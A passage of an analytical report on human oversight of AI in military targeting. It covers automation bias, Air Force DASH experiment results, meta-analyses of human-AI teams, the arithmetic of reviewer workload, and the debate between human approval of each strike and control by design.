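Each of these experiments examines a single session, so none can show that people lose skills. A test of skill loss has to measure how well people work without AI after they have used it for some time. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who perform endoscopies with AI assistance. It suggests that repeatedly deferring to the software can erode doctors' ability to diagnose without it.

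The finding matters because these doctors were trained professionals doing their own work, unlike the puzzle solvers. Endoscopy also resembles part of targeting, because in both a person searches images for something easy to miss while software marks what it has found. An analyst who waits for Maven's yellow boxes may gradually stop searching the rest of the picture. But one study of one specialty cannot show how quickly imagery analysts might lose skill, and no comparable measurement of targeting staff appears to be public.

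Losing a manual skill is not always harmful. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle better than they can, and correcting it by hand makes a crash more likely. Few people would insist that pilots practise setting it themselves. But they still have to monitor the launch. Similarly, an analyst who no longer searches for targets herself still needs enough skill to recognise a wrongly nominated target.

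Whether the loss of skill matters also depends on when the software fails. In an invented example, staff make 16 errors per 100 cases without software and 8 with it, but after a year of relying on it their unaided rate rises to 24. They would still make fewer errors on average with the software unless they had to handle at least half of their cases without it. But an enemy who can jam the links or destroy the servers will try to do so when the fighting is heaviest. A force might lose the software for only 5% of the year and still have to handle a large share of its most urgent cases during that time.

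Studies that compare people's performance before and after they adopt AI would also miss its effect on new staff. New analysts may never learn to do the work manually, like drone pilots who train only in automatic mode, so they would have no earlier performance to compare.

### How far the civilian results carry over

The studies' findings conflict less than they appear to, because the participants were in different positions. Someone who opens a chatbot has chosen to ask for help with a puzzle, and believing a wrong answer does little harm. A soldier who approves a strike takes some responsibility for killing people, so refusing is the cautious choice, although in air defence refusing might endanger friendly troops. Civilian puzzle results therefore probably overstate how readily trained soldiers would accept a strike recommendation in a calm setting.

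Military work could also make over-trust worse. In both the aircraft task and the first chatbot experiment, the machine was wrong about half the time. An analyst whose tool is right 98% of the time may see dozens of good recommendations before a bad one, and people tend to check less after a machine has been consistently accurate. Weeks of correct advice, fatigue and a superior waiting for the next target could produce a higher error rate than any of these short experiments did.

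The chatbot results show that people can accept a machine's answer even when they have full authority and plenty of time to reject it. That general pattern is more likely to carry over to targeting than the percentages are. A commander should not assume that West Point graduates will accept 8.3% of wrong target nominations, or that other people will accept 80%.

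## Experiments on whether a team beats the person or the machine alone

To find out whether a team beats the person or the machine alone, researchers need to score all three on the same task. How often people follow bad advice does not show whether they would have done better without an adviser, because good advice may have prevented more mistakes than bad advice caused. A team that beats the person justifies buying the machine, but it must also beat the machine to justify keeping the person for the sake of performance.

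### The Air Force's DASH experiments

Since 2025 the US Air Force has tested software for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces in combat, at a series of events called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The events take place in Las Vegas and last about two weeks. Companies and a team of military programmers write the software during the events, and battle managers try it in simulated combat and tell the developers what to change.

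*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the first event, in which American and Canadian battle managers worked with five teams of programmers. The software proposed responses to an object or unit, such as attack, rescue or resupply, within limits such as the rules of engagement. At the second event, the software matched weapons to targets. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, whose reporter watched part of the event, says that when an order arrived, the software ranked the available weapons and often included reasons for the ranking. British personnel joined the third event, in which the software drafted whole plans, including routes and supporting forces. A larger experiment in May 2026, called MASH, linked all three functions.

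These are the main results that the Air Force and its officers have made public:

| Event | People alone | Software alone | People with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025: possible actions | Baseline | Three times as many valid solutions; error rate similar to people's | Average decision time fell to a seventh; no accuracy figure |
| DASH 2, July 2025: choice of weapons | Three plans in about 16 minutes | Ten plans in about 8 seconds; accuracy similar to people's | No accuracy figure |
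| DASH 3, September 2025: whole plans | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans valid | Up to 90% faster; 97% of the best tool's plans valid | No accuracy figure |
| MASH, May 2026: all three functions | 50 to 60 minutes per task, for one crew | No figure | Five or six tasks in that time, for the same crew; no accuracy figure |

The gain in speed is large, though the figures vary. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop that the software in DASH 2 made recommendations 16 times faster. Based on the times a general gave in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), it was about 400 times faster per plan. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. That is about 300 per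 problem, far more than anyone can read, so in practice a battle manager would look only at those the software ranked highest. The Air Force has not published the share of these top-ranked solutions that were valid, which matters more than the average across all solutions.

The general said not all of the plans would have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, so a reviewer would need expertise to notice them. One company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and Ohlund said a single fix would have raised this above 90%. The programmers had only two weeks, so these error rates are weak evidence of how often a finished product would make mistakes.

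DASH 3 produced the most striking result, 97% against 48%. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports both figures, but the 97% is for the best of several tools, while the 48% describes people's typical performance. Ohlund gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The problems involved space, cyber and naval forces, but most participants had trained for air operations. They also had to use unclassified approximations of the weapons data they normally use. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the briefing material so its software could read it.

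The result still matters because a real war would also give planners unfamiliar problems and little time. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing material, and the people often forgot or misremembered it under pressure. But Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and drafting plans is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

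### What the Air Force has not published

The most important missing number is the share of plans that were valid when people used the software. In DASH 3, it could have been above 97% if battle managers removed the last bad plans, or well below that if they made good plans worse. A lieutenant who took part called some of the software's outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. This suggests that people reworked the outputs, but it doesn't show whether the plans improved.

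DASH 1 compared human-machine teams with unaided people, but the crews worked without the software first and then faced similar scenarios with it, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Practice may also explain some of the MASH crew's gain, because their captain compares one week with the next in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026).

MASH also linked tools from different companies, each using the previous one's output. Errors accumulate in such a sequence, as they do in a kill chain. If three tools were each right 90% of the time, independently of one another, only 73% of the final plans would be free of errors. In July 2026 Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

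All of these results come from the Air Force, which ran the experiments. Henley, who works in public affairs for the Air Force's 505th Command and Control Wing, doesn't give the number of participants or the criteria for a valid plan. At a later event, software measured each trial as it happened, so the Air Force has detailed data, but Henley reports no scores in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*.

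### Results from 106 other experiments

Researchers outside the military have often compared people, machines and teams on the same task. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, whose participants included doctors, students and paid online workers. It reports each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

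| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

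On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the team did worse than the stronger partner alone. In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, much as an analyst accepts or rejects a target nomination. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain in creation tasks comes from only 34 results and could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

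Which partner was stronger mattered more. In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that the meta-analysis includes, people classified birds or looked for fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI that was right 73% of the time on both tasks. On the birds, people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%. On the reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team scored 69%, below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine.

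These averages support conflicting predictions for DASH 3. The team is favoured because drafting a plan is a creation task, but the best software was far better than the people, which favours using the software without them.

In most of the experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person had the final say. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to show that dividing the task works. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about a team in which software searches the images and an analyst finds out what a building is used for, although that arrangement may be more promising.

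### Do newer studies change the picture?

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the average loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues considered only studies from 2022 and 2023. A follow-up by the same group, the self-updating automated meta-analysis *AutoAnalysis* (2026), does not support the conclusion that newer teams do better. It puts the team 0.35 below the better partner and 0.53 above people alone. Its confidence intervals overlap with the earlier ones, so teams have not necessarily become worse. Only 171 of its 1,955 results include a score for the AI alone, so most of this research cannot show whether the person adds anything.

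Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that such experiments underrate teams because participants have no chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 studies behind the 2024 result. In a typical study, people completed about 30 trials in one session, without practice or feedback on their answers. On average, teams beat the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.30 when participants saw the AI's explanations and learned the correct answers, but fell short by 0.31 when they saw only the explanations.

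The gain of 0.30 is uncertain and could be zero, and none of the studies varied feedback on purpose, so something else about them may explain the difference. It is still plausible that feedback helps, since people can hardly learn when to distrust a machine if nobody tells them when it was wrong. Berger and colleagues add that late or unreliable feedback hinders learning, which would limit the benefit for most targeting staff.

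Teams can also do better at making decisions. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order with the help of a standard algorithm and a language model. They scored about 10% higher than the better of two pairings, a person with the algorithm and the language model with the algorithm. This is encouraging for ammunition supply, a similar problem, but less so for choosing targets.

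### When a reviewer improves a machine's results

Suppose a machine gives 1,000 yes-or-no answers, of which 900 are right. A reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *w* of its correct answers. The team's accuracy is then

0.9(1 − *w*) + 0.1*c*.

If a machine answers 900 of 1,000 cases correctly, a human reviewer improves on its accuracy only if the percentage of its errors she corrects is more than nine times the percentage of its correct answers she overrides. If she overrides 5% of the correct answers, she spoils 45 of them and has to correct more than 45 of the 100 errors. The team's accuracy is then 88.5% if she corrects 30% of the errors and 91.5% if she corrects 60%, compared with 90% for the machine alone.

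In Cabrera's bird experiment, the AI made 27 errors for every 100 birds, so the team must have corrected at least 17 of them, or 63%, to reach 90% accuracy. In the hotel review experiment, people must have overridden at least 4 of every 73 of the AI's correct answers.

For a machine with accuracy *a*, the catch rate has to exceed the override rate by a factor of *a*/(1 − *a*), which rises steeply as the machine improves:

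| Machine's accuracy | Required ratio of *c* to *w* | Catch rate needed if *w* is 5% | Highest tolerable *w* if *c* is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 12% | 26% |
| 90% | 9 | 45% | 6.7% |
| 97% | 32 | Impossible | 1.9% |
| 99% | 99 | Impossible | 0.6% |

A reviewer who overrides 5% of correct answers cannot improve a machine that is right more than about 95% of the time, even if she catches every error. Some people therefore want to remove reviewers once machines are good enough. As a machine improves, a reviewer also has to catch a larger share of its errors to be useful, but she may catch a smaller share because people tend to check a reliable machine less.

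People seem to find it hard to catch a high share of AI errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered questions that an AI model was unsure about. Seeing the model's two best guesses raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points when the model's answer was right. When the model's answer was wrong, the gain was only 5 points, which could be due to chance. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested people who checked the work of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate.

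Reviewers are also unlikely to catch errors they share with the machine, for example because both rely on the same outdated database. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) represents this as a correlation between human and machine errors.

Whether a reviewer helps also depends on the conditions. A reviewer who catches 30% of a machine's errors and overrides 5% of its correct answers lowers its accuracy from 90% to 88.5%. If new terrain or better camouflage cuts the machine's accuracy to 70%, she raises it to 75.5%, provided her own rates stay the same. A force that removed her after tests in good conditions would lose her help when the machine became less accurate.

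### Rare errors with grave consequences

Average accuracy counts a missed missile launcher and a bombed school as one error each. In the example of 1,000 nominations, the reviewer who catches 30% of the errors prevents 30 wrong strikes but refuses 45 valid targets, which makes the team less accurate than the machine alone. Her review is still worthwhile if a wrong strike is more than one and a half times as bad as a missed target. If the machine were right 99% of the time, she would prevent three wrong strikes and refuse about 50 valid targets, so a wrong strike would have to be more than 16 times as bad. That ratio is more plausible for a warehouse, which staff can look at again the next day, than for an incoming missile.

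Some wrong strikes are also far worse than others. If a machine wrongly targets nine empty sheds and a full school, a reviewer who catches only the sheds has caught 90% of the errors but missed the worst one. The Air Force's percentages of valid plans similarly do not distinguish a plan that would waste fuel from one that would endanger civilians, although battle managers consider both problems.

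Vaccaro and colleagues accept that people may be worth including even if AI is more accurate on average, provided they reduce rare but very severe errors. They suggest scores that weight each error by its severity. But people may not catch the worst errors. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* missed small mistakes that had a large effect on the result. Ordinary tests will seldom contain enough severe errors to measure how often reviewers catch them. If one nomination in 1,000 is a school, a test with 1,000 nominations will contain about one, so researchers would have to plant many more.

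## The dispute over human approval: support the decision or automate it

Hardly anyone in this dispute defends having a person click "approve" without looking. Those who want AI only as an aid would give people enough time and information to make each decision themselves. Those who favour more automation argue that people cannot do this in a fast, large war, and that commanders should settle the hard questions earlier, when they design and test the system.

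### Prediction and judgement

One of the main arguments for human-led decisions comes from economics. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, split a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a tank, and "judgement" to mean deciding how much each possible outcome is worth. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, gives the example of a weather forecast. Software can estimate the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet.

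Goldfarb and Lindsay expect human judgement to become more valuable as prediction becomes easier, because there will be more decisions to make. If software finds a thousand vehicles a day where an analyst working by hand would find ten, there are a thousand decisions about whether to attack instead of ten.

They allow for an exception. If people can say in advance exactly what to do in each situation, one act of judgement covers many predictions, and software can handle the cases. Some medical diagnoses lead straight to a standard treatment, for example, whereas the right treatment for diabetes or depression varies with the patient. Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how difficult the judgement is and how much data there is:

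| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Well-defined judgement | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky and may hit the wrong target |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines should work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

They wrote this in 2020, when military AI mostly classified things. Language models now draft courses of action and rank options, which looks a lot like judgement. The distinction between prediction and judgement still holds, because a model that recommends sparing a bridge gets its priorities from its training and from instructions that people wrote. But the forecast that people will matter more is less certain. Even if AI increases the need for human judgement, a force that needs a thousand judgements a day may not have enough people to make them,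 and may let the software's default priorities stand.

### Poor data and an enemy who changes the problem

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell list eight conditions under which machine learning works best, and Lindsay finds that war meets almost none of them. The conditions include large sets of examples, clear goals and feedback, no need for common sense, and a problem that does not change quickly. Another condition, tolerance for error, looks easier to satisfy because armies accept many mistakes, but they accept fewer in a hostage rescue than in an artillery barrage. Lindsay adds that if AI speeds up war, the problem will change faster, which makes it harder for AI to work.

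His main historical example is David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on President Reagan's missile defence programme in the 1980s. Parnas argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before the war it was built for, and that the enemy could change the characteristics of its weapons on the day of the attack. Programmers had made earlier military software reliable by repairing it in the field, sometimes flying out to ships by helicopter, but a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

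The war in Ukraine supports much of this argument, since jamming and new camouflage have repeatedly made tested systems less accurate. But the war has also lasted long enough for engineers to fix these systems, and soldiers add hundreds of thousands of enemy objects to the Delta map every month. Data on armoured vehicles is no longer scarce there, but more pictures of tanks will not make up for the usual lack of data on what goes on inside a particular building.

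Goldfarb and Lindsay add that a clever enemy will target commanders' judgement as well as the software's predictions. If software gets better at finding command posts, the enemy can put them where an attack would be legally doubtful or politically damaging. The commander may then face a harder choice than before, even if the software locates the command post perfectly.

### Law, accountability and legitimacy

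In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike could comply with international law, while a policy adviser asks whether it should go ahead. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, illustrates the second question with the case of a commander responsible for many deaths. His location is known and a strike would be lawful, but he is talking to a faction that is secretly exploring a ceasefire, his compound is near a site of great cultural importance, and he is about to leave. Summers argues that no algorithm can resolve this, because someone has to weigh values that have no common measure and accept responsibility for the result.

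An algorithm could produce an answer if someone specified how many lives one month of ceasefire talks is worth, but no one has the authority to set that number in advance for every case. A minister can defend a decision about one commander to parliament and allies, who may disagree with it but can see who made it and why.

Summers thinks this kind of restraint has military value because it holds alliances together and maintains public support for a war. He also wants investigators to be able to reconstruct mistakes. After the 2021 drone strike that killed civilians in Kabul, investigators could establish what the analysts had seen and assumed, but they would learn much less from a target nomination whose reasoning nobody could trace.

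Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that the most pressing ethical risk is commanders using AI as a pretext for giving up their responsibility for judgement. Yet according to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, published Australian doctrine sets no standard for a commander who has under 90 seconds to approve a strike recommended by AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require by law a minimum level of human involvement in lethal decisions. Such a law would ensure that a person is accountable, but that person might have no real chance to find a mistake unless the law also required enough time and information.

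In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), a former Army Ranger platoon leader, describes a 2009 battle in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in one place. He authorised his men to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately accepted responsibility for the mistake, telling his commander that the decision had been his.

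He concludes that AI should inform such decisions but not make them. He writes that software that combined the reports and flagged contradictions might have helped him, but that it cannot judge whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding or planting a bomb. His own case is awkward evidence for this, because human judgement failed even with plenty of support. It better supports his point about accountability. His claim that AI "structurally cannot" replace people in close combat is also too strong as a prediction, since better software may one day tell a broom from a rifle more reliably than an exhausted soldier can. Inferring a stranger's intent is harder, and software may remain limited at that for longer.

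### Hill and Gerras's conveyor belt

A person who makes the final decision with AI's help can still go badly wrong. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a CNN report that American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship during the Iran war because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported that it carried parts for nuclear weapons. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the error. The report does not explain how, so it is unclear which safeguard worked.

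In their 2024 essay *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, make a broader case against relying on people. They attack the reasoning behind "humans with AI", which is that people and machines can each do things the other cannot, so a team of both has more abilities than either alone and will outperform both. Hill and Gerras argue that even if the premises are true, the conclusion may be false, because people may make the whole system work worse. Their argument fits the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that teams did worse on average than the better partner alone.

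The title refers to an episode of the American sitcom *I Love Lucy*. Lucy and her friend Ethel have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps getting faster. When they fall behind, they eat the chocolates or hide them in their clothes. Their supervisor sees that no unwrapped chocolate has got past them and orders the belt sped up.

Hill and Gerras predict that military staffs will go through three steps. First, sensors, autonomous weapons and the links between them create more decisions, which are also more complex and more urgent. Second, people cannot keep up, so a bottleneck forms and the information behind each waiting decision gets older. Third, people look for relief. They can ask for help, but everyone else is just as busy. They could give up, but military culture discourages it. So they improvise, and Hill and Gerras expect three kinds of improvisation:

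- They *bundle* decisions. An officer might approve a package of 40 strikes as a single decision without knowing much about any of them.
- They *defer* to the machine and skip the prescribed checks, as the Lavender testimony describes.
- They *alter its settings* without permission. They might lower the priority of some decisions, extend response times, ask for shorter summaries or let the software handle more cases alone.

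Each of these reduces one person's workload but may cause trouble elsewhere, while the records still show a human in the loop. If an officer postpones a group of decisions, another unit may act believing he has already made them. Hill and Gerras borrow the idea of "normal accidents" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that small errors easily grow into disasters in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another.

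The essay offers little evidence that staffs behave this way, apart from the testimony about Lavender, but the behavior is psychologically plausible. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) reports that the 30-second limit in Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiment roughly tripled the odds that people would follow a wrong answer instead of overriding it. For example, if people followed three in four wrong answers without a limit, tripling the odds would raise that to nine in ten.

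The argument depends on who controls the pace of targeting. Hill and Gerras assume that people cannot slow it down, which is true when an enemy is firing missiles at them. But in Gaza and on the first day of the Iran war, commanders largely chose how many targets they wanted and when, much as the management sets the speed of the belt in the chocolate factory. They could have slowed the pace, though their staffs may have felt as helpless as Lucy.

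The essay also doesn't show that the machine would choose well without people. Hill and Gerras suggest that an AI designed to weigh risks to human life might make more compassionate choices than a person using AI for support, but this is untested. They also cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others in which people saw job applicants as less human after learning that an algorithm had selected them. If analysts react to targets the same way, AI support could make human judgement harsher.

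### How many reviewers would it take?

Reviewing a thousand nominations a day at 30 minutes each takes 500 hours of work, which requires about 21 people on duty at all times. One person reviewing them all without a break would have 86 seconds for each. The table shows the minimum number of reviewers needed on duty around the clock for other workloads.

| Nominations per day | 5 minutes each | 30 minutes each | 2 hours each |
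|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 21 | 84 |
| 10,000 | 35 | 209 | 834 |

A force needs about 88 people working 40 hours a week to fill 21 posts day and night, and more to cover leave, illness and peaks. The 21 posts provide 504 hours of work a day, four more than needed. If 50 extra nominations arrive one afternoon, the reviewers will need more than six days to catch up. If 400 of the day's nominations arrive within four hours and cannot wait, the force needs 50 people on duty during that time.

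Suppose the force has only ten people on duty. They can review 480 nominations a day, and the queue grows by 520 a day. After a week, 3,640 nominations are waiting, and a new one will wait more than seven days. The reviewers can avoid this backlog by cutting each review from 30 minutes to 14. The bottleneck Hill and Gerras describe can therefore occur without any enemy action.

But 88 people is a small number for a force that can strike a thousand targets a day. Israel's target centre reportedly had 300 soldiers, and the American targeting cell of 2003 had some 2,000 staff. Finding enough skilled reviewers may be harder. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that commanders develop intuition through practice, and that deferring to AI erodes it. Their argument rests on the work of the military theorist Carl von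 Clausewitz, not on measurements. If they are right, a force that automates the work for ten years cannot restore good review just by hiring people.

Summers gets the 86 seconds by dividing 24 hours by the thousand strikes that opened the Iran campaign, but staff can review fixed targets before the first strike. The same 500 hours of review, spread over the preceding month, would have come to about 17 hours of work a day, which three people could cover.

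Adding reviewers lets a force examine more targets but does little to speed up the decision about any one of them. Specialists can check different aspects of a target at the same time, but even a hundred of them cannot complete a 30-minute review of a missile that will land in two minutes. The argument that people are too slow is therefore strong when each decision is urgent, but it is mostly about budgets and schedules when the problem is the number of decisions.

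### What should a reviewer do?

A 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief argues that a reviewer who repeats the machine's work gives up most of the benefit of having the machine, while one who doesn't has no clear purpose. The essay compares hurried reviewers to Microsoft's "digital escorts", Americans who entered code written by engineers in China into US government systems because the Pentagon restricted foreigners' access. Many did not understand the code. The essay concludes that such approval causes delay without adding safety, and that a force should either slow or narrow the work until reviewers can actually check it, or admit that the system is autonomous and design its controls accordingly.

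Checking a target is often much easier than finding it, which offers a way out of the dilemma. Software may have to search ten thousand photographs to find one suspicious building. The reviewer can check what the building is used for without repeating that search, using information the software did not have. In Minab, a search of public listings online would have shown a school.

### Control by design

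Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, offers the most developed alternative to human approval of each strike in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute. He argues that a last-minute override is least reliable when the stakes are highest, because the operator is rushed, stressed and short of information. He says people should make the important decisions earlier, when they set the system's rules and test it.

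Santoro's main example is a white van that approaches soldiers after intelligence has linked a threat to a white van. The soldiers judge it by its speed, its route and whether its behaviour is normal for the area. Santoro argues that if such cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they are not, he says, the soldier is relying on intuition shaped by fear and fatigue.

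Any rule for stopping vans has to balance missed threats against harm to innocent people. Suppose 1,000 white vans pass and ten carry explosives. One setting of the software flags nine of the ten and also 50 harmless vans. A stricter setting flags seven of the ten and five harmless vans. The first setting catches two more bombs but flags 45 more innocent drivers. A soldier facing one van cannot tell which setting is right. Santoro concludes that political and military leaders should make that choice beforehand, through doctrine and rules of engagement, and that software can then apply it consistently.

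Santoro expects the objection that every battle is different. He asks why a frightened person should do better in a situation so new that a model trained on extensive data cannot cope. This is a fair reply if the person knows only what the machine knows, as his argument largely assumes. But people can often find out more by stopping the van at a distance, calling a local contact or waiting for a second drone. They may also recognise that the situation is unfamiliar, whereas a model might give a confident wrong answer.

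Santoro would keep people in operations but have them watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a change in the pattern of engagements, instead of second-guessing individual strikes. This would help against an algorithm that stops working in bad weather, but would do little against an error like the one in Minab, where a single wrong record among a thousand targets would not have changed any pattern.

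Santoro, Goldfarb and Lindsay all accept automation where people can settle the judgement in advance. Santoro thinks people can do so for most of the decisions that matter in combat, while Goldfarb and Lindsay think such cases are rare in war. American policy allows for both views because it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve every attack. In a monograph for the Army War College, Deveraux (2026) urges the Pentagon to define that judgement across the whole engagement process and not to fixate on what an operator can do after switching a weapon on.

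Others go further and argue that machines may come to fight more lawfully than people. Heller (2023) writes that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and feels no rage, whereas real soldiers are biased, frightened and tired. He considers it only a matter of time before machines comply with the law of war better than human soldiers do. Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, similarly argues that well-designed and controlled weapons, used by experienced operators, can make the use of force more ethical. Bo, in a reply to Heller, rejects the comparison between humans and machines as flawed.

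Heller is right that critics should compare machines with real soldiers rather than ideal ones. The machines should also be judged as they will be in practice, with faulty data, hurried testing and commanders who change the settings. People design, deploy and supervise every such weapon, so the realistic choice is how to divide the work between people and machines.

Control by design also changes who answers for a mistake. Santoro would extend the existing distinctions between honest mistake, negligence and intentional wrongdoing to engineers, buyers and the leaders who authorise a system. That is sensible, and it would cover people who now escape scrutiny. But Goldfarb and Lindsay warn that when many people share in a judgement, "everyone is responsible, and no one is". A court would find it far easier to question the officer who approved one strike than forty people who each helped set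 a threshold.

### Fewer targets, reserved judgements and narrow automation

Besides hiring reviewers, a force can nominate fewer targets. At 300 a day, seven people on duty at all times could spend 30 minutes on each. How much the force loses depends on what the other 700 strikes would have achieved. Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that by the end of the Cold War there was no conclusive evidence that systematic targeting had concrete effects on enemies, although NATO had built an elaborate apparatus for it. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that strategic air power failed again in Iran even with AI's help. A campaign can fail politically while many of its strikes save lives, for example by destroying missile launchers. But if commanders cannot say what the last few hundred targets on a list would achieve, they lose little by waiting until someone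 has checked them.

Summers proposes that allied governments agree on which judgements to reserve for people before they fully integrate these systems. He would let those limits change as the technology improves. He also wants review to change. In his War on the Rocks essay, he expects governments to have to trust AI more than they now find comfortable, and he would use AI to challenge recommendations on legal, ethical and strategic grounds during targeting.

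This would let reviewers spend their limited time on the hardest cases. If 50 of 1,000 nominations raised difficult political or ethical questions, five reviewers on duty could spend two hours on each. But something has to pick out those 50. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, warns that AI can narrow a commander's options before the commander sees them. The Minab building would probably have passed as routine, because a naval building is an obvious target in a war with Iran. The rules for reserving a case for human review would have to cover doubtful evidence as well as sensitive targets.

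Another option is to automate only narrow defensive tasks. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, where there are fewer sources of error. The Cipher Brief's essay makes its strongest case for automation in cyber defence, where attackers have cut the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use from about a year in 2021 to less than a day in 2026. A software patch is also easier to undo than a strike. But a defensive purpose is not enough to justify automating a task, because the surroundings matter as much. Patriot was defending troops when it shot down friendly aircraft.

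The main objection to these limits is that an enemy may not adopt them. The think tank cep warns in *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* that a state that imposes human control alone takes on drawbacks without matching benefits, unless states can verify each other's commitments. This is a serious problem for missile defence and for fights between drone swarms. It is a weaker reason to hurry the review of a strike on a warehouse, because the warehouse does not become more dangerous when the other side automates its targeting.

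### Which disagreements can evidence settle?

| Premise | Kind | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Overloaded staff bundle decisions, defer or change settings | Empirical | Exercises that raise the workload and record what staff do |
| Commanders can specify the right judgement in advance | Mostly empirical | Tests of pre-set rules on cases their designers have not seen |
| An enemy who removes people gains a decisive advantage | Empirical | Contests between forces with and without human approval |
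| Restraint preserves alliances and public support | Empirical | Studies of how allies and voters react to wrongful strikes |
| Avoiding one wrong strike is worth missing a certain number of targets | Value | Political decision, informed by likely consequences |
| A person should decide whenever the state kills someone | Value | Moral and political argument |

People on both sides sometimes present value judgments as facts. A supporter of automation who calls the machine "better" has already decided how to weigh a missed launcher against a bombed school. Someone who says that human approval prevents mistakes may really believe that a person should decide even when approval does not prevent them.

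The two beliefs would lead to different choices if trials showed beyond doubt that a machine attacks 10 wrong targets in every thousand by itself and 20 when people approve each strike. Anyone who chose the machine would be accepting that no human being had considered whether to kill the people at those targets, while anyone who still insisted on approval would be accepting ten more wrong strikes per thousand so that a person would decide and answer for each strike. Nobody has published such trials for targeting yet, so both sides can still claim that their preferred arrangement would also save more lives.

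## Designing teams that keep human judgement central

Current rules require people to exercise judgement over attacks, but hardly any specify how much time, information or help this takes. Armed forces have to decide this themselves when they design their teams. Several measures could help, though the public evidence for most of them is indirect.

### What the American directive leaves out

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to make sure that users can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Pentagon, such a weapon must also have performed well under realistic conditions, and the people who authorise or operate it must act with appropriate care and within the law of war. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*,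 points out that officials often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that American policy does not contain.

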